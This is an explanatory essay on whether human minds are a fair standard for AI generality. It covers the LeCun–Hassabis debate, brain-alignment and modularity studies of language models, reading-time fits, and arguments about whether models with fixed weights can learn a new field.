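Yann LeCun thinks the human mind is a poor standard for general intelligence because it is not general itself. In a 2025 talk in Paris, he said that human intelligence is "quite specialized" (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). Later that year, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

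One of LeCun's arguments is based on counting. Imagine a device that receives n signals, each on or off, and answers yes or no. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of input. A complete rule has to give an answer for each pattern, so the number of possible rules is

2^(2ⁿ)

With two signals there are four patterns and 16 rules. With 60 signals there are about 10¹⁸ patterns, and writing down an arbitrary rule would take about 10¹⁸ bits. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses could store ten bits, which is generous, the whole brain would hold about a thousandth of that. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the brain could apply only a tiny fraction of the possible rules to what the eye sends it.

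The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of these rules are useless. A typical one is like a table filled in by tossing a coin for each of the 10¹⁸ patterns. It has no regularities, so someone who had seen half the table would still have to guess the rest. No brain or computer could learn such a rule except by storing the answers. The argument therefore shows that no finite system can learn every rule, a limit that applies equally to animals, human polymaths and any future machine.

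Rules that matter to people usually have much shorter descriptions. "Are more than half of the signals on?" and "Do the signals spell out a prime number in binary?" each take one line. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ rules have a description of 1,000 bits or less, which is about 125 characters of plain text. These rules are a negligible part of the total, but they include many of the rules anyone would want to learn. Whether people are general depends on how many of these useful rules they can learn, and counting the coin-toss tables doesn't help answer that.

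Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any practical system has to specialise to some extent. But he said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and the large models behind today's AI come close to this. He was appealing to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

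This standard is too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it intelligent. Being able to follow a procedure is also different from being able to discover it. The limits that Hassabis sets aside are often the ones that matter. If a chess program examines ten million positions in a second, a person who spent one minute on each would need 19 years without a break.

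Chess is a better argument for LeCun than counting is, because its rules fit on a page and people still play it badly compared with machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, says that we think Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only because we compare him with other people. Hassabis made his strongest point when he answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747. People have limited memory and attention, but they make up for it with writing, tools and cooperation, and the chess programs that beat Carlsen are among those tools. But nobody builds a 747 alone, so the argument applies more to humanity as a whole than to any one brain.

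Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They criticise Hendrycks and colleagues for defining artificial general intelligence by the standard of a well-educated adult, because they think humans are specialised. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. LeCun (2026) seems a little less strict in an interview in *Daedalus*, where he mentions the hope that more generic models will eventually make a wider range of scientific predictions.

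Goldfeder and colleagues limit their argument to "useful" tasks to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones, and they leave the definition of "useful" to others. But the word also excludes nearly all the rules in LeCun's count, so the count doesn't show whether people can learn a large or small share of the tasks that remain. Goldfeder and colleagues' other evidence, such as chess and the echolocation of bats, does show that some worthwhile abilities are beyond an unaided person.

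This weakens the case for using the human pattern of abilities to predict a model's, since a machine with more memory and a different history could be unable to load a dishwasher and still be far better than any person at some useful tasks. People are still a reasonable standard for a polymath, because poetry, plumbing and number theory are human fields with human specialists to compare a model with.

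Measuring how fast a model learns is a sensible proposal, and it comes closer to measuring acquisition than any exam score does. The result would still depend partly on human judgment, because someone has to choose the tasks. A model that takes an hour to learn a new branch of algebra and a year to learn to fold a shirt could be rated a fast or slow learner, depending on how much of the test consists of physical tasks.

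## What happens when models and brains are compared directly

To find out whether a trained network is organised like a brain, researchers have to study the activity inside both as they process the same text. They usually measure how well the model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity, which they call brain alignment.

### From a story to a brain score

A typical study starts with people listening to a story in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. About every two seconds, the scanner takes a reading for each of many thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels.

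Researchers then run the same story through a language model and save its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes each stretch of text. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used stretches of ten words in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. Because blood flow lags several seconds behind neural activity, they matched each brain reading with activations from eight earlier moments.

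Next, a regression looks for the weighted sum of activations that comes closest to a voxel's readings:

predicted reading = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is an activation and each w is a weight. A regression with so many weights can fit almost anything, so researchers penalize large weights and test the regression only on stories not used to fit it. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual readings for those stories.

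Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, researchers predict one person's recordings from other people's. If that gives a correlation of 0.4 and the model reaches 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in roughly this way. On one set of recordings, the best model accounted for nearly all the variation not due to noise. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. This seemed to be good evidence that the brain's language system also works by prediction, as predictive coding would suggest.

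### Why a high score may mean less than it seems

Part of the early success came from how researchers divided the data. In the recordings that gave the near-perfect score, people read short passages on 24 topics, one sentence at a time. If researchers assign sentences to training and testing at random, sentences from the same passage end up in both, and the regression can score well just by using what those sentences have in common. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Schrimpf and colleagues held out whole topics for testing instead, and the trained models' raw scores fell by half.

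Under this stricter test, untrained networks with random weights still scored about half as well as trained ones. Mixing information from earlier words into later ones helped them. Even averaging all the tokens so far worked better than using a network with access only to the last one.

Much of the rest may come from the meanings of individual words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. It compared a network that takes account of context with a simple list of word vectors, in which "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial bank. The network captured some extra information but did not consistently predict brain activity better. Its early and late layers also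 predicted activity in much the same brain areas, which counts against the popular idea that successive layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain. The main networks in this study were versions of BERT, an older design, so the simple list might do worse against a current model.

Even a high score would not establish a shared mechanism. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss critics' comparison of language models with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but wrongly had them moving in circles upon circles. Suzuki and Sugawara think that models can still show how something could happen. If a linguist says that nobody could learn grammar from examples without inborn grammatical rules, a network that learns it without them is a counterexample, at least for a learner with that much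 data. To explain how people actually learn grammar, a model's parts would have to correspond to mechanisms in the brain, and Suzuki and Sugawara argue that the parts of current models don't.

But brain scores do seem to measure something real. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites an experiment in which Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, and the sentences had the intended effect. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to be worse at predicting brain activity, and the models' command of language got worse too. One would expect both results if models and brains use some of the same information about language, though they could still process it differently.

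A single score for the whole brain also hides how different regions specialise. Sourati and colleagues used instructions or fine-tuning to make six versions of a model, each specialised in one kind of content, such as numbers, space or social life. They then tested whether each version was the best of the six at predicting activity in the brain areas that handle its kind of content. For the social version, these were areas that people use to think about one another. The matching version's average rank was better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. The effect was modest, with an average rank of about 2.9, where 1 is best and chance would give 3.5. Scores for the whole brain hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the effect.

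### Forty-six tasks and the neurons behind them

People with damage confined to the brain's language areas may lose much of their ability to speak or understand language, yet still do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. Partly for this reason, neuroscientists distinguish a language network from networks for formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds.

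One possible reason for this division is that it saves energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's supply, and it uses less when only a few neurons are active in each task. Nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons, so Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for the same divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, all released in 2024 or early 2025 (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026).

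Of the 46 tasks, eight were about language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and 20 were about formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine were about the physical world, such as judging whether an object would float, and nine were about social situations, such as judging how someone would feel after a classmate shamed them in front of the class.

Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. One pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, with the answers 101 and 102. Suppose a model is working on the first sum, and someone replaces one neuron's activation with its value for the second. If this makes the model more likely to answer 102, the neuron matters for addition.

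Checking every neuron like this would take more than a million runs for each pair, so Han and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

importance = (activation for 86 + 15 − activation for 86 + 16) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for the first sum and 1 for the second, and its sensitivity is 0.2. Its importance is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so the swap should reduce the preference for 101 by about 0.4. A neuron has zero importance if it responds equally to both sums or has no influence on the answer. The method assumes that a large change has proportionally the same effect as a small one, which is only roughly true.

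Han and colleagues added up these scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about a thousand, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. That gave a list of between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons for each task, depending on the model. They then compared the lists two at a time:

overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on at least one list

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An overlap of 12.9% means that the two lists share about 23% of their neurons, so even tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons. Two random lists of this length would overlap by only about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains share far more neurons than that, so the domains are only partly separate.

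### Disabling the neurons

To test whether these neurons affect the model's answers, Han and colleagues took the neurons listed for one task, such as addition, and replaced their values while the model did another, such as predicting what a program prints. The new values were those the neurons would have had for a slightly altered program with a different output. If predicting the output depends on the same neurons as addition, the model should often predict the wrong output after this change.

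Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not. The table gives the figures for each domain. The last two columns show how much accuracy fell when Han and colleagues interfered with that domain's neurons.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
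|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 25.9-point loss within domains is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If all four domains counted equally, the losses would be 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two losses is not statistically significant.

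These losses are also larger than an ordinary injury would cause, because the substitute values push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero, which is closer to damaging them. The loss within formal reasoning then fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss within social reasoning fell from 5.6 to 1.5. The losses were still greater within domains than across them, but they were far less severe than those of a patient who can no longer speak.

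Silencing more neurons had a more obvious effect. Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of its language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they silenced the physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

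Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. It answered both problems in a pair correctly 77% of the time in language, but only 3% in formal, 5% in physical and 9% in social reasoning. Random guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower in reasoning because it usually gave the same answer to both problems. The neurons for its language tasks overlapped, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate.

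This is useful evidence that the divisions in the larger models don't come merely from the wording of the tasks, since GPT-2 processed the same words. It is weaker evidence that the divisions make a model more capable, because a method that looks for the neurons behind correct reasoning can't be expected to find them in a model that doesn't reason correctly.

### Human categories and different algorithms

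The researchers chose the tasks to fit four human brain networks, so the experiment could not have revealed a division that people don't have. They also used a program to sort the tasks by their neurons, without giving it the domains, and its groups matched the human ones well (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). But they had set the number of groups to four. Many of the tasks have never been given to people in a scanner, so which brain network they use is partly an educated guess.

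Tasks in the same domain also look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for example, follow one template. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by sentence similarity alone, the match with the human domains was 0.39. After they controlled for this similarity, the domains still helped predict which tasks shared neurons, but the effect was only about a third as large as when they controlled for cruder measures of wording.

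Models and brains can divide up their work in similar ways but still do it differently. Han and colleagues compare their result to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. Those wings also show how different two solutions to the same problem can be, since a bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers, while a bird's has feathers. Language models seem to do arithmetic differently from people. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

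Han and colleagues suggest that the divisions arise because different kinds of thinking would otherwise interfere with one another. To predict the last pages of a detective novel, for instance, a model may need to consider the suspects' motives, the path of a bullet and the logic of an alibi at once. Using separate neurons keeps these apart and makes learning more about bullets less likely to damage what the model knows about motives. If this is right, almost any system that has to do many kinds of thinking will tend to divide the work. The likeness to brains would then be real, but it would not be a reason to expect models to resemble people in other ways.

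### Does a single neuron have one job?

An overlap between lists doesn't show what any one neuron does. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. This disputes the standard view that a typical neuron in a language model mixes several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

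This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because a neuron with one narrow job, such as detecting plurals, could be useful in many tasks. But it does not obviously make models more like brains, because many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond to combinations of things, such as which picture has appeared and what the animal has to do with it. If Cammarata is right, neurons in models may have narrower jobs than some of ours.

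### Do better models become more brain-like?

If models grew steadily more like brains as they improved, we might use what we know about people to predict how models will develop. Early results suggested this was happening. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), the similarity between 23 models and fMRI recordings rose with model size and the amount of training data. Larger models also predicted signals from electrodes placed on the brains of epilepsy patients better than smaller ones did.

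Larger models usually produce more activations for each token, which complicates such comparisons by giving the regression more numbers to work with. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked 128 units from every model and found that size no longer reliably predicted alignment. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones after a similar correction.

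Even without this correction, larger models seem to predict brain activity better only up to a point. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights predicted it less well than larger ones, but models with 3 billion did about as well as those with 7 or 14 billion. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found no systematic gain between about 7 and 14 billion.

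The pattern is similar during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight models through 300 billion tokens of pretraining, measuring each at 34 points. Alignment with the brain's language network stayed flat for the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off. It rose along with the models' knowledge of grammar, but their world knowledge and reasoning went on improving long after alignment had levelled off. The link Schrimpf found between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity held only early in training, up to about 2 billion tokens.

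Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 2,000 times as many tokens as these models took to reach their peak. Most of what makes recent models impressive must therefore have developed without any further gain on this measure, unless much larger models behave very differently.

### Too good at predicting words

Reading times provide a separate test that doesn't need a scanner. People spend longer on words they don't expect, so a model that predicts as people do should assign low probabilities to the words that slow them down. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to the model with surprisal, which is the pretraining loss for that word.

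For years, models that predicted text better also fit human reading times better, but the trend then reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 13 models from two families and found that within this range, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal matched human reading times. The larger models were particularly likely to underestimate how long people spend on names.

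A large model may give the last word of "the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" a probability of 99%, for a surprisal of 0.01, while many readers slow down or stop there. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traced most of this mismatch to rare words, which large models learn to predict late in training and much too well. Making the models less confident reduces the mismatch. Raising the temperature to 2, for example, would reduce a 99% preference between two words to about 91%. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) found that such adjustments improved the fit to reading times by up to 89% on its measure.

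Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models and found the same reversal in two sets of brain recordings, although the trend was less strict than for reading times.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests that reading times may depend mostly on crude expectations, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before. A reader's eyes usually stay on a word for less than a quarter of a second, whereas the brain response associated with retrieving a word's meaning occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked out what the sentence means, so the reading-time results don't necessarily mean that large models understand text in a less human way.

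Michaelov and Levy tested this on records of 470 people reading 55 short passages. Simple counts of single words and pairs of words matched reading times better than counts of longer sequences. Language models matched reading times best at the point in training when their predictions most resembled those simple counts. In earlier work on the same family of models, that point came at around 2 billion tokens. After that, the models learned to use more of the context and the match got worse.

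Two billion tokens is close to the 1.75 billion in the earlier estimate of a lifetime's reading, but this may be a coincidence, since teenagers can read fluently after far fewer words. On Michaelov and Levy's account, the worsening fit is also weak evidence about comprehension. A person who has finished a detective novel understands much that their eye movements don't reflect, so a model could become more like that person in what it understands while getting worse at predicting where their eyes pause.

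The division of labour that Han and colleagues measured was largely missing in GPT-2 but clear in all six larger models, so in that respect models did become more brain-like as they learned to reason. Among those six, however, it did not increase with size. Overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap across domains in the largest model, which has 123 billion weights, and 5.9 times in a model with 32 billion.

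Most of this evidence concerns the brain's language network, which contributes little to mathematics or physical reasoning in people, so it is not surprising that a model can learn algebra without becoming more like that network. To find out whether models' reasoning is becoming more human, researchers would need brain recordings of people solving hard problems and activations from models that can solve the same problems. The companies that own the most capable models don't publish their weights, so for now few outsiders could collect those activations.

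## Learning a new field after training

Brains keep learning as they are used, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. This difference matters most for learning a new field, since human polymaths started as novices in every field they know. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model with fixed weights can't learn a truly new field, however much text fits in its context window.

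### Imitating a learner

Byrnes starts with a network DeepMind introduced in 2013, which learned Atari games such as Breakout by trial and error. It began with random weights, and an algorithm adjusted them over millions of steps of play. Suppose developers train a second network, built like a language model, to predict the first network's moves throughout its practice, then freeze the second network's weights and let it play on. Byrnes expects the second network to play about as well as the one it was trained on, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the first would.

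The original system improves because its weights change. An imitator with fixed weights would have to track those changing weights in its activations and compute each change there. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could search every possible program and find the original, including its learning rule, but a real network can only do what its layers can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of millions of learning steps is to run them in a system whose weights change.

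A network can do a little learning in its activations. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a network's layers can mimic a few steps of weight adjustment, using examples in the context window. Byrnes accepts this and thinks future models might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but not what they could work out in a hundred years. He is sceptical of experiments in which a network seems to have learned another program's ability to improve. Someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game may then do it in two because they have learned about that opponent, without having learned how to learn.

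Language models also go through reinforcement learning, so they are not pure imitators. Byrnes thinks his conclusion holds anyway, because the weights are still fixed when people use the model.

### A model that has never encountered a matrix

Byrnes's main thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that turn one vector into another). Developers would remove it from a model's training text, along with everything that depends on it, then put one or more textbooks on the subject into the context window. Byrnes asks whether the model could solve hard problems that the books don't answer, and develop the ideas further.

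Byrnes firmly predicts that it could not. Space isn't the obstacle, since a textbook of 200,000 words comes to about 270,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's window would hold three of them. The trouble is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) does this to the vector (1, 1):

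(2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) = (3, 3) = 3 × (1, 1)

The definition of an eigenvector is easy to follow for a reader who knows how to multiply a vector by a matrix. Other readers will find it, and most of the sentences around it, to be what Byrnes calls "gobbledygook".

A language model has a limited number of steps to make sense of such a sentence. For each token, it runs through its layers once, in order. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers. Each layer can also use stored activations from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. At layer 50, for instance, the model can use what it had computed about the definition of a matrix by layer 49, but not what it computed at layer 100. Reading more text adds parallel calculations, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain in which each step depends on the last. Researchers call the length of this chain serial depth.

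Suppose, for illustration, that working out each new concept from the previous one takes ten layers. The model could then get through a chain of twelve concepts, but it would have hardly any layers left for the actual problem. A concept already in the weights takes far fewer layers, because training has adjusted the early layers to recognise it. Students get a similar benefit from studying for a few months. An idea that took all their attention in the first week is automatic by the tenth week, so they can use it to understand something harder.

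### Can written reasoning make up for the missing layers?

A model can write out its reasoning before answering, and each token it writes becomes input to the next pass through its layers. A model with 126 layers that writes 10,000 tokens has performed up to 1.26 million layers of computation in sequence. In the discussion that followed Byrnes's argument, a critic suggested that this could be enough to learn a new field. The model might work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to the way it processes text. On later passes, its early layers could turn that explanation into a usable concept and store it as activations, which would serve much the same purpose as new weights. Reinforcement learning could train models to write good explanations and detect when one hasn't worked.

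Byrnes replies that the textbook already contains explanations, and that anything the model writes only adds to the textbook. At every new token, the model has to make sense of all of it again with the same weights. He compares this to a student sending her notes back in time to herself before she had studied the subject. Her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

Byrnes and the critic agree that results from upper layers can reach lower ones only through written tokens, which is a narrow channel. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. They also agree that current models would fail the linear algebra test. They disagree about whether any text could explain a new concept well enough for a model to use it within a single pass and build on it. Byrnes thinks no such text exists for a concept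 like the eigenvector, while the critic thinks a better-trained model might be able to write one.

A model could probably manage without one for a while. The example above is all school arithmetic, so the model could translate each new term back into multiplications and additions whenever it came up. But the number of steps grows quickly. If every definition uses the concept below it five times, a concept six levels up unpacks into 5⁶ = 15,625 basic steps. A model might therefore do exercises from the early chapters but become far too slow, or make mistakes, in the later ones. This failure would be less complete than the one Byrnes predicts, but it would still stop the model from extending the field.

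### Models with gaps in their education

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. It would be expensive because developers would have to find and remove all linear algebra from the training data, where it appears throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics, and then train a large model from scratch. Researchers have since tried smaller experiments with a similar design.

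One way to create a gap in a model's knowledge is to train it on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It should know nothing about programming, since digital computers did not yet exist. They put example programs in the programming language Python into its context window and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

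That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation. Larger models of this kind also did slowly but steadily better. But the examples didn't explain the language as a textbook would, and the model had other handicaps. Software had scanned most of its training text from paper, with many errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed, although simple corrections raised this to 70%. Some later text had also slipped in, so the model knew about the New Deal and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also points out that modern tests make it hard to tell whether such a model reasons badly or just isn't used to modern language.

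In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of old language by filtering modern web text. They kept only what an American child might meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age eleven, and trained a model with 5 billion weights on the remaining 88 billion tokens. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model replied that it was "a cat with two faces", which suggests that the filter worked.

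They then gave the model mathematics problems from within and beyond the elementary curriculum. The two groups of problems were about equally easy to read. In some conditions, the context window included three worked examples of the same type of problem.

| Examples in the context window | Correct, up to fifth grade | Correct, beyond fifth grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Worked solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
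| Worked solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Questions and answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

When the examples were short, the model wrote shorter answers and did much worse, so the examples clearly affected it. But even the best ones didn't help with the harder problems. Step-by-step explanations of the method made no difference either. Reinforcement learning helped only slightly, and adding harder problems to it brought no further improvement. A control model trained on unfiltered text gained much more from the same reinforcement learning.

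These results are what Byrnes would expect, but they are far from a decisive test. The explanations ran to about a hundred words, much less help than a textbook gives, and Li and colleagues say that learning from context may be stronger in larger models. *Nothing from Something* used even smaller networks and found that training them on sums with positive single digits did not prepare them to handle zero, whether or not they had learned language first. It relates this to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than those they already have, because they couldn't frame it as a hypothesis. But people did come up with zero, so either Fodor was wrong or the concept was already within their reach.

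### Learning a language with frozen weights

The best evidence on the other side comes from a model trained without any language. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network of 300 million weights entirely on sequences generated by small random programs. Each sequence came from a new program, so the network couldn't do well by memorising them and had to learn to find the pattern in whatever sequence it received.

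They then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in six languages, one byte at a time (a byte is one English letter, or about a third of a Chinese character). A predictor that treats every byte as equally likely needs 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, so it had learned a great deal about each language from the context alone. The same network learned to count from lists of numerals, including how to continue after 99.

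This shows that a network with frozen weights can learn something substantial. However, predicting the next letter fairly well is much easier than understanding an article, and the network still did worse than modern language models. Its grasp of numbers was also shallow. Someone who understands how digits work can compare two three-digit numbers as easily when they are close as when they are far apart. After 8,192 examples, the network picked the larger number 97% of the time when one was double the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth.

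The network's design also differs from the one Byrnes describes. Fifteen of its twenty layers keep a running state, which they update with every byte. Over a million bytes, they make a million small updates in sequence, so the number of layers limits the network less strictly. Byrnes accepts that such a network could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but doubts that training would ever produce one that does so on a useful scale.

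Training also seems to affect how well a model uses new definitions. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes small models that copied a similar-looking ending from the context instead of working out the right one. Training on a billion more tokens of passages that define a term and then use it didn't help, but adding artificial exercises that made up just 3% of the training mixture reversed the copying almost at once. This supports the critic's view that models could learn better from context with the right practice, although one definition involves a much shorter chain of ideas than a course in linear algebra.

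### Notes, adapters and changing weights

The simplest way for developers to supplement the context window is a file of notes that the model writes and consults later, as in the humanoid robot test. Notes work well for information such as where a company keeps its test files. They help less with a concept the model doesn't understand, for the reason Byrnes gives about the student's notes. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that a model can fit only a limited number of notes into its context window.

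Changing the weights is the obvious alternative, but new training can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with a single weight can't do two tasks that need different values of it. With billions of weights, training is more likely to find a change that helps with the new task and hardly affects the old one. According to the essay, large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks in early experiments, and the harder problem now is getting one piece of learning to help with the next. Some companies already update models in use. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has done so as often as every five hours.

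Another approach is to train a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in front of it. Doing this separately for every document is slow. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to produce the necessary change directly from the document. The change takes the form of an adapter, two thin grids of numbers, A and B, whose product is added to a grid of weights:

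new weights = old weights + B × A

An original grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 8, A and B have a total of 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Sakana reported near-perfect recall of a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as the model's context window.

That is an impressive feat of memory, but the adapter can only reproduce what the model could already do with the document in its context window. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook there, it won't understand it with the adapter either. A more promising version would go chapter by chapter, putting the basic concepts into the weights before the model starts on the harder ones. Byrnes would count that as real continual learning, since the weights change, but he doubts that models could use it to develop new concepts on their own.

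In test-time training, a model's weights change while it works on a task. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried this in 2024 on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Briefly training a model on variations of each puzzle's examples raised accuracy up to sixfold, and a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the puzzles. The rules were new to the model, but each was small and independent of the others.

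*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model retains from a long document when its weights change as it reads. A frozen model answers questions with the whole document available, and again with only the end of it. A model whose weights changed as it read the document then answers with only the end available. If the scores were 80%, 30% and 50% respectively, the weight changes would have recovered 20 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 40%. A high percentage would show good memory for the document, which is necessary but not sufficient for learning a field.

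Google's nested learning, introduced in November 2025, lets parts of a network change at different rates, some constantly and others only rarely. This is closer to the brain, where synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Google reported that a small network of this type, called Hope, predicted text better than standard networks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Hope could learn a subject that was missing from its training.

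In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues described a model that edits its own weights. Downes (2026) thinks the work may come to be seen as a turning point, and reports in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the ability to repair a deliberately damaged model improves with size. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the main experiment, a model with 27 billion weights examined its failures on mathematics problems and found a pattern of activity that distinguished finished answers from those that had run out of tokens. It changed its weights to weaken that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Much of this gain probably came from finishing answers to problems it already knew how to solve, much as a student who learns to manage their time in exams gets better marks without learning any more mathematics.

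### How often does a model need a new field?

This would matter less if models rarely needed to learn a new field, and Byrnes himself gives a good reason to think they often don't. A person who had read two billion lines of code could probably finish a day's programming task without learning anything new, because almost every task recombines familiar ideas. The critic makes a similar point about AI research, where the main concepts are already well developed and may still allow plenty of progress. The Riemann proof apparently needed no new type of mathematics either. And when people do develop a new field, they write about it, so later models will be trained on that writing.

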